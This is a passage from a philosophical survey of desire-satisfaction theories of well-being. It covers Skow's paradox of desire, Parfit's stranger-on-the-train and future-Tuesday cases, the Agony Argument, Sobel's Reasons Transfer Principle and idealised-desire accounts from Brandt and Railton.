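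Heathwood thinks that a person's welfare gives her a reason to act, but may not by itself give other people one. He thinks their reasons depend on what would be good overall, which depends partly on whether she deserves her welfare and perhaps also on whether it comes from something base or pointless. This helps with the case of the terrorist, since nobody wants to say that we have even a slight reason to help him. But Heathwood concedes a lot about the grass counter, because the critic wanted pointless satisfactions to count for less, and he now allows that they may do so when we decide what to do for other people. He and the critic could agree about exactly how to treat the grass counter and disagree only about whether to call him well off.

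A critic might also ask whether we would wish the counter's life on a child. Parents usually want good things for their children for the children's own sake, so their wishes should be some guide to what they think is good for their children. Heathwood replies that besides welfare, we also want the people we love to be good people and to achieve worthwhile things.

Suppose a parent knows that her daughter will spend her life either counting blades of grass or playing the cello, and that satisfaction would exceed frustration by 100 units in either life. She would surely choose the cello. A desire theorist can say that the two lives are equally good for the daughter and that the parent prefers the more excellent one. But suppose the margin in the cellist's life would be only 80. If the parent still chooses the cello, the desire theorist has to say that the parent is making her daughter worse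 off for the sake of excellence. I doubt many parents would describe their choice this way. They would more likely say they were choosing the better life for their daughter.

This counts against the simple theory, but not decisively. Parents can confuse their own ambitions with their children's interests, and in the example they choose desires for someone who does not have any yet. If the daughter had already grown up wanting only to count grass, the same parent would probably want her to be able to do it.

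### Wanting to be badly off

Richard Kraut describes a man who feels so guilty about his past crimes that he punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job. The job makes him miserable, as he intended, so getting what he wanted is plainly bad for him.

Heathwood replies that the theory can explain this. Someone who is bored must want to be doing something else, so the man's days are full of frustrated desires. If these have a total intensity of 12, and his desire to be badly off has an intensity of 4, he scores −12 + 4 = −8. Satisfying this desire can never outweigh the frustrations, because then he would not be badly off and the desire would not be satisfied. The theory therefore implies that his life is going badly whenever his desire to be badly off is satisfied. It also implies, less plausibly, that he is better off than a colleague who has the same daily frustrations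 but does not hate himself, since the colleague scores −12.

This reply assumes that the desire to be badly off is weaker than the frustrations. If it is stronger, the theory leads to a contradiction. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, describes someone who wants a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, and mostly does not get them. Counting only these desires, his welfare is −6. He also wants, with an intensity of 10, to have a negative level of welfare.

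- If this last desire is satisfied, his welfare is −6 + 10 = 4. But this is positive, so the desire is not satisfied.
- If it is frustrated, his welfare is −6 − 10 = −16. But this is negative, so the desire is satisfied.

Let *N* be the total welfare from a person's other desires and *k* the intensity of his desire to have negative welfare. The desire can be satisfied only if *N* + *k* is below zero, and frustrated only if *N* − *k* is zero or more. The problem therefore arises when *N* is at least −*k* but less than *k*, because the desire can then be neither satisfied nor frustrated. Kraut's man avoids the problem with the numbers above, because −12 is less than −4. It arises in Skow's example because −6 lies between −10 and 10.

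Heathwood thinks this is not a special problem for desire theories. A similar contradiction would arise if someone's only desire were that none of his desires be satisfied, and that example does not involve welfare. Everyone needs a solution to it, and he expects the same solution to rescue the desire theory. One possible solution is that nobody can have such a desire.

Skow agrees that this is a good answer when the example does not mention welfare. To want something is, roughly, to be disposed to bring about some possibilities rather than others, and no consistent set of possibilities fits a desire that all one's desires be frustrated. But he thinks it is much harder to deny that someone can want to be badly off. He imagines a man in a bar who is full of self-loathing and knows some philosophy. The man says that he understands what welfare is and wants his own to be negative, and that his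 reason is not that he thinks he deserves punishment. It would be strange to tell him that he doesn't want this.

The denial also has odd results in other cases. Skow supposes that the man is eating peanuts, which he wants with an intensity of 20, while also wanting to be badly off with an intensity of 10. His welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, and there is no contradiction. But once his desire for the peanuts falls below 10 as he eats, he would have to stop wanting to be badly off, though as far as he can tell only his appetite has changed. Skow also describes two people, here called Ann and Ben, who have one desire each. Ann wants Ben to be well off, and Ben wants Ann to be badly off. If Ann is well off, Ben must be well off too, since that is all she wants. But Ben is well off only if Ann is badly off. Someone who tried to avoid every paradox by declaring desires impossible would have to say that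 two people could not have this pair of desires, which is even harder to believe.

Skow therefore changes the theory so that desires can be satisfied by degrees, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. A desire contributes its intensity multiplied by this degree. Suppose, for example, that the man's desire to be badly off is satisfied to a degree of 0.1 for every unit by which his welfare is below zero. At a welfare level of −3, the desire is satisfied to a degree of 0.3 and contributes 10 × 0.3 = 3. His total is then −6 + 3 = −3, which matches the level we started with. The problem is that if he only wanted his welfare to be below zero, he has what he wanted, yet his desire counts as satisfied only to a degree of 0.3. The solution seems more natural if he wanted to be very badly off, because a mild misfortune would then give him only part of what he wanted.

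The paradox shows that the simple formula needs some adjustment, but it does little to support the grass-counter objection, because it would arise even if the theory excluded every desire for something pointless or cruel.

### The stranger on the train

Heathwood defends the simple theory against all these examples, but he thinks it is "probably false" because people can want things that seem too remote from their own lives to affect how well those lives go. This reason is unrelated to defective desires.

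In the best-known example, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who has what is believed to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. An unrestricted desire theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he thinks is implausible.

A desire theorist cannot answer this by appealing to excellence or morality. Wanting a stranger to recover is neither pointless nor cruel, and his recovery is good, but we don't think it is good for Parfit. This is the best evidence that separating welfare from other values does not protect the theory from every counterexample.

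Concurrence gives a partial answer. If Parfit has forgotten the stranger by the time of the cure, he no longer has the desire that the cure would have satisfied. But Lukas points out that this does not help with other remote desires. He imagines wanting the total number of atoms in the universe to be prime. The number is either prime or not while he has this desire, so the theory implies that his welfare depends on which it is.

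Lukas also thinks concurrence excludes too much. If he learned that soldiers had abducted his grandfather's sister during the Second World War, he would want them not to have murdered her, although whatever happened to her happened before he was born. He thinks his life would be better if that desire were satisfied. Without concurrence, however, the theory has to count desires that people have lost. Lukas considers a man whose former desire to retire to Florida had an intensity of 10, and whose present desire to live elsewhere has an intensity of 1. If he moves to Florida anyway, he scores 10 − 1 = 9. Lukas replies that nobody has only two desires. A real man who had changed his mind would probably want to be near his family or in a cooler climate, and Florida would frustrate those desires as well. But anyone who rejects concurrence loses Heathwood's explanation of why people don't benefit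 from receiving a gadget they have stopped wanting.

Lukas recommends accepting that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit, and thinks we can explain why it seems not to be. Over a lifetime each of us has an enormous number of desires, most of them about our own experiences, work, families and friends. The wish about the stranger is one mild, peripheral desire among these, so satisfying it makes a tiny difference, which we mistake for none. Because Parfit cares a little whether the stranger recovers, Lukas concludes that the recovery must matter a little to how well Parfit's life goes.

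Lukas's explanation changes Parfit's example. He asks us to suppose that the desire is rather mild, but Parfit wrote that he strongly wants the stranger to be cured. If the desire has an intensity of 8, the theory implies that the cure benefits Parfit as much as getting anything else he wants that strongly for the same length of time. Few people who found the original claim implausible will find this easier to believe.

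A deeper disagreement is about whether something can benefit a person without changing him. Shelly Kagan finds it overwhelmingly plausible that it cannot, because a person is just a body and a mind, so a benefit to him must alter one or the other. Lukas answers that welfare is how good someone's life is for him, and that his life includes many facts that are not about his body or mind alone. For example, a biographer would have to mention that Lukas was in St Louis when he wrote this, though a perfect duplicate of him could have existed somewhere else. Lukas thinks that wanting something that turns out to be true can be part of a life in the same way. This shows that a desire theorist can coherently reject Kagan's principle, but it gives us no reason to think that Lukas's life would go better if he wanted the universe to contain a certain number of atoms and it did.

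Other desire theorists have tried to exclude remote desires. Parfit's Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life, but Lukas objects that Parfit could want to live in a world where the stranger is cured. Mark Overvold proposed a stricter rule, on which a desire counts only if what the person wants could not be the case unless she existed at the time. Heathwood points out in his survey that this would exclude a fan's desire that her team win, even if she cares about it as much as about anything in her own life.

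In his dissertation, Heathwood prefers a theory on which welfare consists in the perceived satisfaction of desires. On this theory, Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's recovery unless he believes it has happened. But Lukas objects that the theory gives the wrong result about a businessman, described by Thomas Nagel, whose family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him. Since he believes he has what he wants, the theory implies that he is no worse off than if their affection were real. Desire theorists had used cases like this to argue against hedonism. Heathwood accepts the overlap with hedonism and argues that the most plausible desire theory is equivalent to the most plausible form of hedonism. His theory also implies that the man with the staged films is as well off as the man with the real ones, and that the grass counter is still doing well, since he knows he is counting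 grass.

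## Whether the future-Tuesday case counts against desire theories

Parfit's example supports a claim about rationality. Almost everyone agrees that the agonising operation is worse for the man, so the case counts against a desire theory of well-being only if the theory ranks that operation as better for him.

The irrationality of the preference does not settle whether satisfying it is good or bad for the man, because satisfying an irrational preference can be good for a person and satisfying a rational one can be bad for him. Chappell discusses another of Parfit's examples, in which someone chooses a painful death to save several other people. This is what he most wants to do, though he knows it will be worse for him because the rest of his life would have been well worth living. His choice does not seem irrational. Similarly, Parfit can be right that the Tuesday man's preference is irrational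 without the desire theory implying that satisfying it is good for him. What the theory implies depends on which of his desires it counts.

### Monday's preference and Tuesday's pain

Suppose the man can have the operation on Tuesday, when it would cause a pain of 10, or on Wednesday, when it would cause a pain of 2. Each pain lasts one day, and the numbers measure how strongly he will want it to stop while he feels it. On Monday he does not care about Tuesday's pain at all, but he wants to avoid Wednesday's with an intensity of 2.

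- If a theory ranks the operations by his preferences on Monday, the Tuesday operation costs him 0 and the Wednesday operation costs him 2. Tuesday is better for him by 2.
- If a theory includes concurrence, it counts what he wants at the time of each pain. The Tuesday operation costs him 10 and the Wednesday operation costs him 2. Tuesday is worse for him by 8.

These sums leave out the satisfaction of being free from pain on the other day. Including it would double both differences without changing either ranking.

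Heathwood's simple theory includes concurrence, so the original case does not refute it. Parfit stipulated that the man cares in the normal way during each Tuesday, which is enough to make his agony count. The case does count against a theory on which whatever a person prefers at the moment of choosing is better for him. An economist who equates welfare with preference satisfaction and infers the man's preferences from his Monday booking would conclude that he has chosen the better operation for himself. So would a theorist who asks him on Monday to rank his possible lives as wholes. Giving him more information first would make no difference, since he already knows how much each operation will hurt.

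Desire theorists could also reject concurrence and count his desires at every time. Suppose they multiply each desire's intensity by its duration, and he has wanted for five days to avoid pain on Wednesday. The Wednesday operation frustrates this desire, which lowers his well-being by 5 × 2 = 10. It also frustrates his desire during the operation for the pain to stop, which lowers his well-being by another 2, for a total of 12. The Tuesday operation still lowers it by only 10, because he never minded it in advance. The theory therefore implies that Tuesday is better for him by 2, and the difference grows if he starts thinking about the operation earlier. An ordinary patient would have spent the same five days wanting to avoid the Tuesday pain, which would have lowered his well-being by a further 50. This is a real counterexample to such a theory, and it would apply to Lukas's theory if he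 counted duration, as Heathwood does.

### When a satisfied desire benefits someone

Desire theorists need concurrence, or something like it, to explain when people benefit from satisfied desires, which makes it a stronger defence than if they had adopted it only to deal with cases like this one. If someone wants a cold drink now and has one now, the benefit presumably comes now. The timing is less clear when the person has the desire at one time and gets its object at another.

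Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, compares six views of when a person benefits from getting what he wants. Four of them allow him to benefit from getting something he has stopped wanting. They place the benefit at the time of the desire, at the time he gets the object, at whichever of these times is later, or at a "fusion" of the two, much as a football match takes place over two halves with a break between them. The other two, concurrence and the view Choo prefers, imply that he does not benefit.

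Choo tests these answers on Gary, who at twenty-one loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan. He joins a Japanese company, hoping it will send him there. By his late twenties he has lost interest, and at thirty, when he neither wants to go nor wants not to, the company posts him to Japan for two years. Choo thinks that living in Japan does not in itself make Gary better off. Gary does not seem to benefit at thirty from something he no longer wants, or to have benefited at twenty-one, years before he got it. If this is right, the Tuesday man gains nothing on Tuesday from a preference he had only on Monday.

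Some philosophers explain Gary's case without concurrence. They suggest that at twenty-one he may have wanted to live in Japan only if he would still want to when the time came. If so, his desire was never satisfied, and any desire theory can agree that he did not benefit. This explanation does not help with the Tuesday man, because his preference does not depend on his later agreement. He knows on Monday that he will mind the pain on Tuesday, and he prefers the Tuesday operation anyway.

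*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* reaches a similar position from a harder kind of case, in which a person's choice affects what she will want. A philosopher must choose between teaching at Oxford and working as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. If she takes the teaching post, she will come to prefer teaching to fiddling. The paper suggests that what matters is how she feels about her life while she is leading it. On this test, the Tuesday man's attitude during the operation matters, not the one he has while booking it.

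A theory that separates the time of a benefit from the time of the desire must also explain how large the benefit is. In the calculation above, the wish to avoid Wednesday's pain lasted five days and the pain lasted one, and it is hard to say which duration should count. *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* argues that the view that people benefit at the time of whichever comes later, the desire or its object, gives implausible answers about how much they benefit. Concurrence avoids this difficulty because it counts only the time when the desire and its object overlap.

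The main disadvantage of Concurrence concerns desires about the past. In another of Choo's examples, Helen sang karaoke at university without caring whether she sang well. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did sing well, she benefits at fifty. Concurrence excludes this benefit, as it excludes any benefit to Lukas from the fate of his grandfather's sister. Choo therefore counts desires about the past, but doesn't count a desire about the future if the person has lost it by the time what they wanted happens.

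On both Choo's view and concurrence, the man gains nothing from Monday's preference. On Choo's view, the Tuesday operation is even worse for him if he spends Thursday wishing he had not suffered on Tuesday. So a desire theorist who finds Helen's case convincing can give up strict concurrence and still deal with Parfit's original example, provided that wanting something in advance adds nothing to the value of getting it.

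### The Agony Argument

Parfit's later argument from future agony is aimed at subjectivism about reasons. It extends the Tuesday man's indifference to every day of the week, and runs as follows:

1. Someone knows that a future event would cause him a period of agony.
2. He has no present desire to avoid it, and would have none after ideal deliberation, which means thinking carefully with full information.
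3. According to subjectivism, what he has reason to do depends on his present desires, or on the desires he would have now after ideal deliberation.
4. Subjectivism therefore implies that he has no reason to avoid the agony.
5. But everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it.
6. Subjectivism is therefore false.

As Sobel points out, the future-Tuesday case is more difficult for subjectivists than the traditional objection that they cannot give everyone a reason to be moral. Many subjectivists are willing to say that a person who doesn't care about morality may have no reason to act morally, but few want to say that a person who doesn't care about his own future agony may have no reason to avoid it.

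Parfit considered the objection that the second step is impossible, because a state is not agony unless the person strongly wants it to end. He replied that this is true only of present agony. Someone can know that he will be desperate for a future pain to stop and still not care about it now. The third step allows subjectivists to appeal only to present desires. Lin (2017) agrees in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons* that the argument threatens versions of subjectivism with this limit.

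Michael Smith tried to show that subjectivists can criticise the Tuesday man without abandoning their view. According to Sobel, Smith argued that the man's desires are less coherent than they could be, because he treats future Tuesdays differently for no reason, and that ideal deliberation would remove the difference. Parfit replied that subjectivists cannot call the distinction arbitrary, because they would have to claim that we have reason to care less about a pain if it is milder, but not if it falls on a Tuesday. That is a claim about what is worth caring about, and subjectivists deny that there are any truths of that kind. Chappell adds that coherence is not enough, because the man could also make his desires coherent by ceasing to care about future agony on any day.

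In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith also questions Parfit's idea of a reason. Parfit thinks nothing more basic explains what a reason is. Smith suggests, following Judith Jarvis Thomson, that a reason to want something is evidence that it is desirable. He allows that everyone may well have a reason to want to avoid agony, but on his account we still have to ask what makes avoiding it desirable.

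A desire theorist about welfare can agree with Parfit that the man has a reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's agony, whatever he wants on Monday. On her theory, the agony will be bad for him because it will frustrate a strong desire while it lasts, which gives him a reason to avoid it. As Heathwood argues, a person can hold the desire theory of welfare without accepting subjectivism about reasons, so a desire theorist can accept every step of the Agony Argument.

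The argument therefore counts against the desire theory only for someone who derives that theory from subjectivism about reasons. The premises of that derivation imply that, because the man is indifferent on Monday, avoiding Tuesday's agony is not good for him. Anyone who cannot believe this can reject one of the premises and still hold the desire theory.

### Whether future desires give reasons now

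Sobel wants to keep subjectivism while accepting that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. He therefore rejects the view that only present desires give reasons, and proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, under which a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to make it easier to get. The man will have a reason of strength 10 to be free of pain on Tuesday, and one of strength 2 to be free of pain on Wednesday. The principle gives him a reason on Monday to prevent each pain. If the reasons keep their full strength when they transfer, he should choose the pain on Wednesday, although he does not yet care about the pain on Tuesday.

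Sobel argues that subjectivists can impose this principle even on a man who does not care about his future desires, because they have always accepted some requirements of this sort. They usually agree, for example, that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk ought to prefer tea to milk, whether or not he cares about being consistent. The transfer principle only requires people to take account in advance of what they will care about, and does not assess those concerns. If Parfit still refuses to call this subjectivism, Sobel thinks subjectivists should give up the name and keep the view, since all reasons would still come from things that people happen to care about.

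Thomas Hurka objected that if future desires give people reasons now, past desires should too. A child of five may want to drive a fire engine when he is fifty, but this gives him no reason to drive one at fifty if he lost interest decades ago. Sobel answers using R. M. Hare's term "now-for-now" desires, meaning desires at a time for something at that same time. If only these desires provide reasons, the child's wish never provided one, so he has no earlier reason that could carry over to age fifty. This restricts reasons in the same way that concurrence restricts welfare, and a subjectivist who accepted both restrictions would never have to advise the Tuesday man to choose the operation that is worse for him.

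Chappell objects that the principle explains why the man has a reason to avoid the agony but not why he has a reason to want to avoid it. Sobel could say that the future desire provides both reasons, though he would still have to treat a future desire for agony in the same way.

Other subjectivists reject the principle. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, reports that most of them, if not all, were "currentists" until Sobel replied to Parfit. Currentists hold that only a person's present desires are basic sources of reasons. Shemmer describes a young mountaineer who jumps between rocks on the edge of a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he may spend the rest of his life disabled and cursing his younger self, but he does not care at all now. A currentist says he has no reason to be careful unless it would serve something else he cares about now.

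Shemmer is a currentist himself, but he thinks Sobel has not justified the transfer principle. Sobel says that following the principle serves a person's concerns, but this assumes that the person's future concerns should guide him now. The fact that the man on Monday and the man on Tuesday are the same person is not enough to justify the principle either. Shemmer points out that his birthday in ten years will also be his, yet he has no reason to celebrate it today. He also thinks the restriction to now-for-now desires is implausible, because most of our basic desires, such as wanting to dance tonight, are about the future.

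This last objection has less force against concurrence, because a woman who wants to dance tonight will still benefit when she dances, if she wants to then. But a theory of reasons has to take account of her desire earlier, because she must decide in the afternoon whether to cancel her other plans.

Shemmer relies more on a different objection, that the transfer principle does not match how people deliberate. People vary widely in how much weight they give their future reasons, largely because they vary in how much they care now about their future needs, and we do not usually think them irrational for this. He argues that if future reasons had to count exactly as much as present ones, everyone would be irrational, because nobody weighs them equally.

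Currentists still have to explain why nearly everyone thinks the Tuesday man has a reason to avoid the agony. According to Shemmer, Sharon Street argues that almost all of us have present desires that future agony would frustrate, such as a general desire for future well-being, and that we wrongly generalise from our own case. Shemmer thinks this doesn't fully fit how people deliberate. Someone who wants another cigarette much more than she wants to be healthy at seventy may still think she ought to resist.

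Shemmer suggests a compromise. He thinks people are sometimes justified in adopting stable policies towards their future reasons, and that these policies can be protected somewhat as a constitution is. A passing desire is then not a ground for breaking or repealing the policy, even when the person is reconsidering it. On this view, future reasons have authority for some people on some occasions, so the Tuesday man may have a reason to choose Wednesday but is not guaranteed to have one.

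This disagreement about reasons is difficult, but all these philosophers can give the same account of the man's welfare. A currentist who thinks the mountaineer has no reason to use a rope can still say that the fall would be very bad for him, and that Tuesday's agony will be bad for the man who chose it.

### Filling in the man's psychology

Street thinks that Parfit's man seems irrational largely because we imagine him in so little detail. In her 2009 essay *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she considers in detail what he would have to be like, and suggests that such an eccentric need not be making any mistake if his values are coherent. Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, describes Street's two versions of the man and adds a third.

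Street's midnight version, in which the man regrets his decision once Tuesday begins, is the closest to what Parfit wrote. Street observes that the man is then at war with himself, because his earlier selves have to trap his Tuesday self, knowing that he will resist, to spare the later selves they care about. Chappell says it is almost as if a new person took over the body every Tuesday, which makes it hard to tell whether we are reacting to the man's irrationality or to his cruelty towards someone who has not agreed to suffer. Concurrence handles this version easily, since the Tuesday operation lowers his well-being by 10 regardless of who planned it.

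In Street's other version, the man, whom she calls Indy, is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Some strange evolutionary history has given him a psychological cycle in which he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of walking on hot coals. He is calm about Tuesday's pain before and during it, and does not regret it afterwards. When we imagine him this way, his choice of the Tuesday operation no longer seems crazy.

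Indy is a harder case for Heathwood's theory than Parfit's original man. If Indy doesn't want the pain to stop on Tuesday, it frustrates no desire. The Tuesday operation then doesn't lower his well-being, the Wednesday operation still lowers it by 2, and concurrence implies that Tuesday is better for him by 2. This gives critics of desire theories the example they needed, a man who prefers the option that is better for him according to the theory.

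But Chappell doubts that Indy is indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that he had stopped minding his pain, and infer that it was Tuesday. His detachment comes first and merely coincides with the day. His pain may also feel different on Tuesdays, so he may simply prefer to have his operations when they will not make him suffer. Most people with his constitution would prefer the same.

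Chappell therefore describes a man whose psychology is the same every day and whose preferences refer to Tuesday under that description. If he falsely believes that today is Wednesday, a pain feels as agonising to him as it would on any other day. Chappell then has him choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, either of which would be produced by an experience machine that can, if necessary, make him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays must choose the intense suffering.

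Chappell thinks this choice creates a dilemma for Street. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering on Wednesday, he is sane, but he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and his usual detachment had hidden this. If he chooses the intense suffering on Tuesday, he really is indifferent, but he no longer seems reasonable.

The dilemma works against Street's use of Indy to make Parfit's man look sensible, because the details that made Indy sympathetic also changed what would happen to him. It doesn't prove that genuine indifference is irrational. Street could accept that Indy would choose the intense suffering and insist that he makes no mistake, and Chappell's only answer is that this seems as irrational as ever. But Street would then lose the support she got from imagining Indy as a calm monk.

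Chappell's case also helps the desire theorist. While the man is in the machine on Tuesday, he believes it is Wednesday and presumably wants the agony to stop, so under concurrence the agony lowers his welfare by the full 10. A theory based on what he would want if he knew the date might exclude this desire and imply that the agony does not harm him. Here his actual desires seem to be a better guide to his welfare than the ones he would have with more information.

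### Whether the indifferent man suffers

Whether Indy is a counterexample depends on whether suffering consists partly in minding a sensation. Sobel explains that Parfit distinguished three easily confused things: a sensation, such as burning; the person's dislike of it, which Parfit called a hedonic attitude; and, usually, a desire not to be having a sensation one dislikes, which he called a meta-hedonic desire. Parfit thought that the sensation is not bad in itself and that we have no reason to like or dislike it, but that it is bad to have a sensation one dislikes.

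Indy clearly has the burning sensation and lacks the meta-hedonic desire. Street's comparison with the monk suggests that Indy doesn't dislike the sensation, but the word "indifferent" leaves this open, and views of pain differ in what they imply about his welfare.

- On the view that Sobel calls Benthamite, after Jeremy Bentham, some sensations are bad because of how they feel, whatever our response to them. Indy's calm does not make the burning any less bad. If the sensation has a badness of 10, the Tuesday operation is worse for him by 8, and the desire theory wrongly ranks it as better.
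- If pain is bad only when someone dislikes it, and disliking a sensation is a kind of desire that it stop, then Indy does not suffer on Tuesday. The operation really is better for him then, as the desire theory implies. If he does dislike the sensation, the theory counts a frustrated desire.
- If pain is bad only when someone dislikes it, but disliking is not a kind of desire, then a man could intensely dislike a sensation without wanting it to stop. A theory that counted only desires would imply that the operation costs him nothing, although he suffers.

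The Benthamite objection is not very persuasive to someone undecided about desire theories. It assumes that a sensation can be bad for a person who does not mind it at all, which is close to assuming that resonance is false. The example of the monk makes this assumption look doubtful. If he walks over the coals in perfect calm and the burns heal without trouble, it is hard to say what was bad for him about the walk, apart from any damage to his feet.

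The more interesting objection comes from Parfit's own view, which accepts that a person's attitudes make pain bad but denies that the relevant attitude is a desire. He gave several reasons for separating dislikes from desires. We can want to avoid a future sensation, but we can only dislike one that we are having. Dislikes, unlike desires, cannot be fulfilled or unfulfilled. And a desire not to be in a state of disliking a sensation can be fulfilled either because the sensation stops or because we stop disliking it.

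Sobel replies that most of these points distinguish dislikes only from meta-hedonic desires. A dislike could still be some other kind of desire, directed at a present sensation because of how it feels. He also asks what it could mean to dislike one sensation more than another. The natural test is to give someone accurate experience of both and see which they would rather have for its own sake. If that test is right, degrees of dislike correspond to degrees of preference, even if the two are distinct.

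Roger Crisp offers a possible exception, someone who has never felt serious pain and might briefly want it for its novelty without enjoying it at all. Sobel answers that this person wants the pain because it is new, not because of how it feels, and so lacks the kind of preference that goes together with liking. One could answer similarly about people who want pain as a penance, because they want it for what it represents.

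These replies make it difficult to describe a man who suffers on Tuesday without wanting anything to be different. We would have to imagine him hating the burning with an intensity of 10 but having no inclination for it to end. If this is impossible, then whenever he suffers, a desire theory with concurrence counts the suffering against the operation. If it is possible, desire theorists can still include dislikes among the attitudes that matter for welfare. Sobel thinks subjectivists about reasons may do something similar, because a dislike is also an unfavourable attitude that a person has no reason to have. Desire theorists who count dislikes will agree with a hedonist who shares Parfit's view of pain. Both will hold that the same operation hurts the man more, and that it is worse for him by the same amount.

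## Theories that count only some desires

Many desire theorists deal with strange desires by counting only some desires. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) noted that defenders of the theory seemed to agree in preferring idealised versions to actualist ones. Other philosophers start from actual desires but exclude those the person cannot explain, those that concern too small a part of her life, or those she acquired in the wrong way.

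A restriction on which desires count answers the objection from defective desires only if it excludes the desires that seem worthless and keeps the ones whose satisfaction clearly benefits people. The grass counter, the man with Future-Tuesday Indifference, and Feldman's terrorist, who wants above all to see children suffer, are good test cases.

### Information and clear thinking

Richard Brandt proposed one of the best-known tests in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind, at times when it can affect what she wants. Only desires that would survive this count. Suppose a dog bit a man when he was four, and he still wants to keep away from all dogs. If the desire would fade once he had often pictured how rarely dogs bite, Brandt would disregard it. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's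 Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor offered a post in Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask himself which job he would prefer after the therapy.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton uses an imaginary adviser instead. The adviser is the person himself, but with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and no errors in his reasoning. What is good for the person is what this adviser would want his actual self to want, which may differ from what the adviser wants for himself. Someone who knew every street in Lisbon would have no use for a map, but he would want his ignorant self to carry one. As Bruckner points out, Railton remarked in a footnote that he was not defining welfare, though many philosophers treat his account as a theory of welfare.

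Both tests work well when someone is mistaken about the thing she wants. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. With full information, she would presumably lose the desire. The grass counter, however, might not give up counting even if he appreciated what else he could do. Bruckner argues that critics of desire theories usually describe such people as valuing something the critics consider worthless, not as ignorant or confused. Knowledge need not remove a desire that ignorance did not produce. Rawls's theory also requires knowledge of the relevant facts and careful thought, and he still concluded that counting was good for the man.

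Railton's view of rationality makes this result unsurprising. He thinks our clearest idea of a reason to act is instrumental, meaning that people have reason to do what advances their ends. He discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who understands what justice is, agrees that he is unjust, and does not care. The terrorist could likewise understand exactly what his victims feel. Vivid knowledge of another person's pain makes most people less willing to cause it, but that knowledge may be part of what attracts the terrorist to causing it.

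Parfit stipulated that the Tuesday man already knows the relevant facts. Brandt's therapy might still change him if repeatedly picturing the agony made him dread it, but whether it would depends on his psychology. The result of Railton's test depends on when the man becomes fully informed. If this happens on Monday and his basic concerns stay the same, he will still be indifferent to Tuesday's pain and will advise himself to have the operation on Tuesday. If it happens while he is in agony on Tuesday, he will wish he had chosen Wednesday. More facts would not settle which of these advisers to trust.

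Brandt's therapy can also remove harmless desires. Bruckner imagines that he enjoys eating Rocky Mountain oysters, which are bull testicles, as long as he does not think about what they are. Repeated and vivid reflection on what they are would destroy his desire to eat them. Bruckner thinks he would be better off without the desire, but this is hard to accept if he would have enjoyed the meal immensely and never felt any disgust. Velleman objects more generally that the desires that survive such a test are unlikely to be exactly the ones we have no interest in criticising.

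### Whether anyone could be fully informed

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), written before his defence of idealisation, Sobel argued that no single standpoint could be fully informed in the way these theories need. Connie Rosati published a similar argument in 1995. An adviser who compares all the lives open to a person must know what each would be like to live. Descriptions are not enough, since someone who has never been in love cannot learn from a report how much a life with love would appeal to her. But living one life changes how the next one seems. Someone who has spent forty years as a concert pianist could not find out what counting grass is like for a man who has never enjoyed anything else. Sobel considered letting the adviser forget each life before she began the next and recover all her memories at the end, but he argued that she would still lack a single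 point of view from which to compare them.

Rosati focuses more on personality. What a person notices and cares about depends on her character, so someone may have to be reserved to appreciate a solitary life and outgoing to appreciate a crowded one. If we changed a woman until she could appreciate every life, she might have little in common with her original self, who could reasonably ask why the changed woman's preferences should decide what is good for her. The grass counter raises the same problem in an extreme form, since Rawls stipulated that the man can enjoy only counting. To show him what music is like for someone who loves it, we would have to give him a capacity he lacks, and what he would want then may be a poor guide to what is good for him now.

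A defender of idealised theories can reply by requiring less information. Brandt required only the information that is available. Sobel traces these theories to John Stuart Mill, who held that one thing is better for a person than another if she prefers it for its own sake, apart from moral considerations, when she is fully acquainted with both. Someone who has lived in a city and in a village can make this comparison without having lived every other life. This seems good enough for many ordinary choices, but it works less well when one experience spoils the other. Comparing pairs also may not produce a ranking, since a person might prefer the city to the village, the village to the coast, and the coast to the city.

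### Why a desire theorist should idealise

David Enoch raised a different problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel sets out in detail before replying. If someone wants to know the time, it makes sense to put a new battery in her watch, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery would not make the watch more accurate. According to desire theories, what is good for a person does depend on her desires, so Enoch asks why anyone should correct them. If they are corrected because corrected desires are better at detecting what is good for her, then her good does not depend on her desires after all. If they are corrected only to get more plausible results, the correction looks contrived.

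Enoch also considers an argument from ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully. He thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. But he concedes that his objection is weaker against philosophers who want to revise ordinary ideas about value. Sobel notes that many prominent idealisers presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

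Sobel's main answer is that information ensures a person's preference is about what the options are really like. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, she would clean her palate between flavours and be equally hungry for each. The tester might vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste did not spoil the same flavour every time. These precautions do not assume that one flavour is best for her whatever she prefers. Sobel also doubts that idealisers rigged their theories to get the answers they wanted, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

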